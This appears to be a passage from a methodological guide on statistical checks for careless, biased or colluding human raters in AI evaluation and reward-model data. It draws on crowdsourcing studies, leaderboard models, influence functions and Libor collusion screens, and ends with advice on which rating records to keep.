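A developer can also check each rater's labels against those of the other raters. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label Reddit posts as for Brexit, against it or neither, with eight people labelling each post. In the best test batch, 80% of labels matched the majority, but in the first two full batches only 75% and 71% did.

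The team found that a few prolific workers were not reading the posts. These workers had all completed at least 1,000 tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98%. But employers on the site are often reluctant to reject work, so a high approval rate was weak evidence that a worker was careful.

The team calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority of the other people who had labelled the same posts, and flagged anyone who matched less than 25% of the time. Relabelling the flagged workers' posts raised agreement in the two batches to 87% and 91%. For later batches, the team admitted only people who had already given at least 20 labels and had matched the majority on at least half of them.

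The 25% cut-off is too low to catch most people who label at random. With three labels to choose from, a random labeller would match the majority a third of the time on average, and after 200 labels would have less than a 1% chance of falling below 25%. The flagged workers with many labels probably followed a fixed pattern, such as always choosing a rare label. The later cut-off of 50% is better, though one in eleven random labellers would pass it after 20 labels.

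The easiest way to cheat, labelling every post "neither", would have passed both cut-offs. About 78% of the posts in the final dataset were "neither", so a worker who did this would have matched the majority about that often. But the worker would have scored about zero on a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa.

Rizoiu and colleagues finally dropped every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. This raised overall agreement from 74% to 80%, but the increase came from removing difficult posts and doesn't measure the workers' reliability. Before this step, agreement was lowest on pro-Brexit posts, at 62%.

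Agreement filters work badly on panels of three because each rater is compared with only two others. If those two disagree, there is no majority for the rater to match, and if one of them is dishonest, that person supplies half of the ratings used as the standard.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

An agreement filter counts every colleague's vote equally. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together:

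1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each label when a given answer is right.
3. Recalculate the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first picks A and the others pick B, A still has an 80% chance of being right, provided both answers were equally likely at the start.

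The model can estimate accuracy without an answer key because accurate raters agree with one another more often. Take three raters who make independent mistakes on two-option questions. Let s be twice a rater's accuracy minus 1, and m be twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1. Then m for any pair is the product of their two values of s, which gives

s₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

This calculation fails when raters collude. The table below shows two cases, one where raters 2 and 3 work independently and one where they always give the same answer.

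| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, working independently | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Estimated accuracy | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| True accuracy, with 2 and 3 colluding | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Estimated accuracy | 58% | 100% | 100% |

The model's estimates of rater accuracy are perfect for the two colluders and little better than chance for the best rater. Two honest raters who copied the same chatbot would have the same effect.

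Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, apply a similar idea to leaderboards. They give each rater k an ability θ within the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater k picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θₖ × (score of A − score of B)))

Raters with a higher ability, θ, pick the higher-scoring system more consistently. A rater who votes at random has an ability near zero, and one who usually picks the lower-scoring system has a negative ability. The researchers propose warning or excluding raters whose ability is negative or below a chosen cut-off, after setting aside those with too few votes to judge.

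The formula fits equally well if every system's score and every rater's ability changes sign, which would reverse the ranking. Liu, Li and colleagues choose between the two versions by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, on the assumption that most raters are responsible. In simulations with disturbed ratings, their method reduced the inconsistency in systems' scores to 30% of the level under traditional Elo. Their method also removes Elo's dependence on the order of the votes, which may account for part of that gain.

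A rater's estimated ability provably reflects how closely their votes follow the overall ranking, so it is a poor guide to manipulation that favours one system. On a leaderboard of 20 systems paired at random, each system appears in only 10% of comparisons. A rater who always votes for one system but votes honestly otherwise would therefore keep a high ability score.

### Raters who favour one side of the screen

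A tired rater may keep clicking the answer on the left. The developer can check for this by placing answers at random, recording where each one appeared, and counting how often each rater chooses each side. An honest rater has about a 3.5% chance of choosing one side at least 61 times in 100. Flagging raters at that threshold seems safe when judging one person, but in a pool of 300 honest raters it would wrongly flag about 11.

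Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, designed a test that limits the share of false alarms among the people it flags. They model each choice as

preference for the left item = score of left item − score of right item + side bias of the rater + noise

and assume that most raters have no side bias. For each rater, the method adds a decoy variable that resembles the side-bias variable but has no connection of its own with the votes. It then lets variables into the model gradually, strongest first. If a rater has no bias, the decoy is as likely to enter first as the real variable. The number of decoys that win therefore indicates how many honest people are on the list, and the method sets its cut-off to keep them to about 10%.

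In simulations with 150 raters, 50 of them biased, the test found between 48 and 50 of the biased raters on average, and 10% to 13% of the raters it flagged were unbiased. In a real dataset where 94 people judged which of two faces was older, the test flagged 17 of them. One had clicked left 63 times and never clicked right, and another had clicked left 110 times and right 15 times. Correcting for the flagged raters moved the ranking closer to the true ages of the people pictured.

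A side bias can come from the design of the rating website. In one set of image-quality ratings, the team found that the website had selected the left button by default, so lazy raters could submit that answer without choosing. Changing the website would have prevented the problem more easily than screening the raters.

Even when a test limits false alarms across a list of raters, the evidence against any one of them can be weak. In a dataset on the appeal of universities, the test flagged 36 of 340 raters, including one who had made a single comparison and another who had made two. One or two comparisons are too little evidence to justify taking work away from a rater.

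This test is less likely than an agreement filter to flag honest raters with minority opinions, because random placement makes their opinions unrelated to which response is on the left or right. It is also unlikely to catch a manipulator who favours one system, since that system appears on both sides equally often.

### Raters with an interest in the result

To look for favouritism, the developer needs to know which raters have a link to which systems, such as a job with the company that made one. It can then fit a regression to the scores:

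score = quality of the system + effect of the item + generosity of the rater + β × link + error

The link is 1 if the rater has a tie to the system's owner and 0 otherwise, so β is how much higher linked raters score that system. Suppose the item-adjusted average scores are as follows.

| | The company's system | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who work for the company | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Everyone else | 6.9 | 6.1 |

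The company's employees rate its system 1.4 points above the others, and everyone else rates it 0.8 points above them, so β, the difference, is 0.6. If raters choose between two answers, the developer can add the same term to the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers use this kind of comparison to measure how much sports judges favour athletes from their own country.

The calculation needs all four cells of the table. If linked raters judge only their own company's system, the developer can't tell whether they favour it or score every system generously. If nobody else judges that system, high scores from linked raters could reflect either favouritism or quality.

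This check also needs many ratings. If the error in a single score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point bias in one rater requires about 100 of that rater's scores for the company's system and 100 for other systems. Detecting a bias half that size requires four times as many.

Even a clear result doesn't show why a rater favours a system. Every honest rater likes some systems more than their colleagues do, and people may join a company because they already admire its product. The case for manipulation is stronger if the favouritism began when the rater took the job. The test can't detect favouritism towards an employer the rater never disclosed.

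A permutation test checks whether the suspected rater stands out more than ordinary differences in taste would explain. Suppose five people judge a company's system, and the one rater linked to the company favours it most. If the link made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to favour it most, so the p-value is one in five, or 0.2. A larger gap between the linked rater and the others would not lower it. Nor would having the same five people judge thousands more items, because an honest liking for the system would also persist. On a panel of three, the lowest possible p-value is 0.33.

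Records from other panels solve this problem. Suppose six different panels each have five raters, one of them linked, and the linked rater favours the company's system most in four of the six. If links don't matter, the chance of four or more such results is 1.7%. This is evidence of bias among linked raters as a group, but it doesn't identify which of them were biased.

The developer can also compare systems instead of raters. If one rater has judged 20 systems and their score exceeds the other raters' scores by the most for their employer's system, the p-value is one in 20, or 0.05.

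### Signs of collusion

Colluding raters agree more often than the items and their individual habits can explain. To measure this excess agreement, the developer fits a model like the one above and subtracts its prediction from each rating, which leaves a residual. The developer then calculates the correlation between each pair of raters' residuals on the items both have judged.

To check two raters for collusion, a developer can test whether the gaps between their actual and predicted ratings are correlated. The predictions should come partly from people outside the pair's panel. If the developer just subtracts a three-person panel's own average from each rating, the gaps for any two independent raters will correlate at −0.5, which could hide collusion.

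Fifty raters form 1,225 pairs, so at the usual 5% significance level about 61 innocent pairs would look suspicious. If each pair shared 100 items, the developer would have to ignore correlations weaker than about 0.33 to expect only one false alarm. Two raters who coordinate on a tenth of their shared items and rate the rest independently would have a correlation of about 0.1. At the same false-alarm rate, the check would need more than 1,100 shared items to have a 50% chance of detecting them.

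Raters can also have correlated residuals because they attended the same training or share a religion. The correlation shows that their judgements aren't independent, which matters when counting votes, but it doesn't show that they made a deal.

### What the Libor screens found

Economists used statistical screens on Libor before investigators published the banks' messages. *LIBOR, Screening & Reform* (Abrantes-Metz, 2012) lists four qualities of a good screen: it raises few false alarms and misses few cheats, is easy to use, is hard to evade, and has support from theory or past cases.

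One of these screens flags unusually low price variation, since firms that fix prices often keep them stable. Abrantes-Metz, who builds screens professionally, reports that this one would have identified the participants in two known Italian cartels before the authorities did. Tests on known cartels can't show how often the screen would flag innocent firms.

Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012), in *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, applied this check to one-month dollar Libor by dividing the standard deviation of each day's middle eight quotes by their average. The result was 0.0004 on 3 August 2006 and zero on 8 August, when 14 of the 16 banks quoted 5.37%. It stayed close to zero for a year.

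They consider three explanations: the banks had the same borrowing costs, learned to copy one another without any agreement, or agreed on their quotes in advance. They find the first unlikely because the banks differed in size and risk. Copying should have made the quotes converge gradually, but the change was abrupt. On 9 August, 12 banks moved to 5.33%, a figure that no bank had quoted since June, although none could see the others' quotes before submitting its own. They conclude that an agreement was the most likely explanation, but stress that a screen can't prove one.

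A public event makes the innocent explanation more plausible than they allow. On the afternoon of 8 August, after that day's Libor quotes, the US Federal Reserve ended a two-year run of interest-rate rises. It then left its target unchanged until September 2007. All the banks could react to the news the next morning without speaking to one another, and a steady target would help keep their quotes close together for the following year.

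The screen also gave its strongest warning when Libor was fairly accurate. Bonaldi estimates that the rate was far closer to banks' real borrowing costs in that period than in late 2008, when the banks' quotes were much further apart. Banks could have colluded in the calm period without moving the rate far, but low variation in their quotes was a poor guide to when Libor was inaccurate.

Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, looked for quotes near the fourth-lowest or fourth-highest of the other 15 banks' quotes, where a manipulating bank should often stop. A bank that wants a lower Libor gains by reducing its quote until it reaches the fourth-lowest. Below that point the agent drops the bank's quote, so going lower has no further effect on the average but makes the false quote more conspicuous. The same reasoning applies at the fourth-highest quote for a bank that wants a higher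 rate.

The screen subtracts the boundary from each bank's quote and checks whether too many of the differences are close to zero. Some bunching is normal, so Youle compares the real quotes with quotes simulated from a statistical model. In that model, similar banks can have similar costs, but no bank has a lasting reason to be near the fourth-lowest quote. The real quotes bunched significantly more than the simulated ones.

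This pattern points to banks' contracts more than to their wish to look safe, since investors had no obvious reason to care about the boundary. The two motives can't be fully separated, because banks worried about their reputation also considered their rivals' quotes when choosing their own. In November 2007, Barclays staff thought 5.50% was the right quote for one loan length but submitted 5.30% to match another bank.

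A clustering screen suits AI ratings wherever raters know the developer's cut-offs. If the developer reviews any score more than two points from the panel's median, a manipulator could always stop at exactly two points, and an excess of such scores in favour of one system would be suspicious. A variance screen is less suitable, since clear instructions and easy questions also produce unanimous ratings. In a dataset that keeps only the three most similar ratings, as NVIDIA's does, the developer's own filtering would look like collusion.

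### Finding harmful labels instead of dishonest people

A developer can also start from the finished reward model and ask which training labels made it worse. An influence function estimates this without retraining the model for every label. It needs the model, the labels and a small set of comparisons that the developer trusts:

influence of a label = −gᵀ H⁻¹ h

The vector g describes how the error on the trusted comparisons changes with each of the model's weights, and h does the same for the error on the label being checked. H describes the curvature of the total training error, which determines how far the weights would move if that label counted slightly more. A positive result means that counting the label more would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons.

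In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence scores could identify reversed labels among 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. They reversed 6.6% of the labels in one version so that the longer answer won, and 4.2% in another so that the more sycophantic answer won. A randomly chosen reversed label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy, where 50% would be chance.

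A check with an 80% success rate still produces many false alarms when few labels are bad. If the scores for reversed and untouched labels both follow bell curves with the same spread, a cut-off that flags 10% of the untouched labels would catch 46% of the reversed ones. With 6.6% of labels reversed, three quarters of the flagged labels would be untouched.

The team also examined the original data, with no labels reversed. Of the 100 labels the method scored as most harmful, people judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. Of 100 random labels, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore good for choosing which labels to recheck, but deleting everything it flagged would have removed many correct ones. This check also relied on a small panel, since the researchers thank two people for supplying the human labels.

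About 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the team took them from a different dataset, the success rate fell to 62%. Whoever picks these comparisons also decides what counts as a harmful label. If a developer filled the trusted set with its own political opinions, the check would flag honest labels from people who disagreed as harmful.

The method identifies individual labels, but a developer who knows who supplied each one can add up each rater's influence. This could expose a rater whose votes look reasonable individually but consistently push the model in the same direction.

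### Why honest minorities look guilty

Suppose 20% of a pool holds a minority view that affects half of the items. A careful rater from this group matches the majority on 90% of the other items but only 10% of the affected ones, or 50% overall. A rater who tosses a coin also matches the majority on 50% of items. A developer that uses an agreement filter to remove coin-tossers will therefore remove the minority as well.

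Repeated items distinguish the minority rater from the coin-tosser. If the minority rater votes with their own view 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will repeat a verdict 82% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin-tosser. But a saboteur can be just as consistent as the minority rater.

The developer has to examine what a rater's disagreements have in common to distinguish honest dissent from sabotage. A rater who objects to answers that mention prayer, whichever system wrote them, seems to be expressing an opinion, while manipulation is more likely if the rater votes against one company's answers on every subject. Even then, the rater may dislike something in that company's style. It can help to ask for written reasons, or to test the rater on new answers in which each system's answers are written in the other's usual style.

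If the developer wrongly removes an honest dissenter, it loses an opinion that the rest of the panel may not supply, and the dissenter loses paid work. Until it has investigated, the developer can calculate the result with and without the suspected ratings. If the two results agree, the investigation is not urgent.

### Why a captured panel looks clean

Nearly all these checks compare raters with one another, so they miss a bias that all the raters share. Suppose five honest raters would score a company's system 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7, but the instructions lead each of them to add a point. The scores become 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, with the same spread, the same level of agreement and no outliers.

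In the regression, the extra point becomes part of the system's estimated quality. If every rater has the same link to the company, the regression fits equally well whether the raters are biased by one point or the system is one point better. Gold questions don't help if the company wrote the answers, and a model that estimates rater accuracy would give the lowest scores to raters who ignored the instructions.

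Detecting a bias that the whole panel shares requires a comparison with data from outside the panel. For Libor, economists compared the published rate with similar rates that the panel didn't set. Youle describes one such rate, based on bids in the market for dollar deposits outside the United States. Before August 2007, banks' Libor quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above it, as one would expect. They then fell below it and stayed 10 to 40 basis points below until late summer 2011. The comparison was imprecise because the financial crisis had disturbed the other markets too.

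The equivalent for AI is to have someone with no stake in the result hire a second panel to judge the same answers under separate instructions. If the panels differ, the first panel's internal agreement didn't guarantee a reliable result, though the difference alone doesn't show which panel is right. Comparing the two sets of instructions may explain why they differ.

### Which records to keep

A developer that stores only the winning answer for each item can run almost none of these checks later.

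| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A lasting code for each rater | Tests of accuracy, consistency and side bias |
| Every item offered to each rater, including those they skipped | Finding people who seek out one system's answers |
| Start and finish times | Finding impossibly fast work, or verdicts that always follow a colleague's |
| The system behind each answer, and the side it appeared on | Tests for favouritism and side bias |
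| Each rating before anyone averages or drops it | Tests for collusion and clustering |
| Raters' declared interests, dated instructions and reasons for removals | Tests for conflicts of interest and signs of capture |

Records of skipped items matter because a manipulator may choose where to vote. Suppose one system appears in 10% of the comparisons that raters receive. Someone who has judged 200 comparisons should have seen that system in about 20 of them. If it appears in 45, the probability of an excess that large arising by chance is less than one in a million. The developer could notice this without assessing the votes themselves.

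Timings are easier to fake, since a rater who guesses can wait before clicking. But they can show that an account worked for 20 hours without a break, which suggests that several people share it.

These records include people's opinions and jobs, so the developer should store names separately from the codes and limit who can link them. It should also give an outside auditor a copy as the ratings come in, because a developer that holds the only copy can remove inconvenient raters before anyone runs a test.
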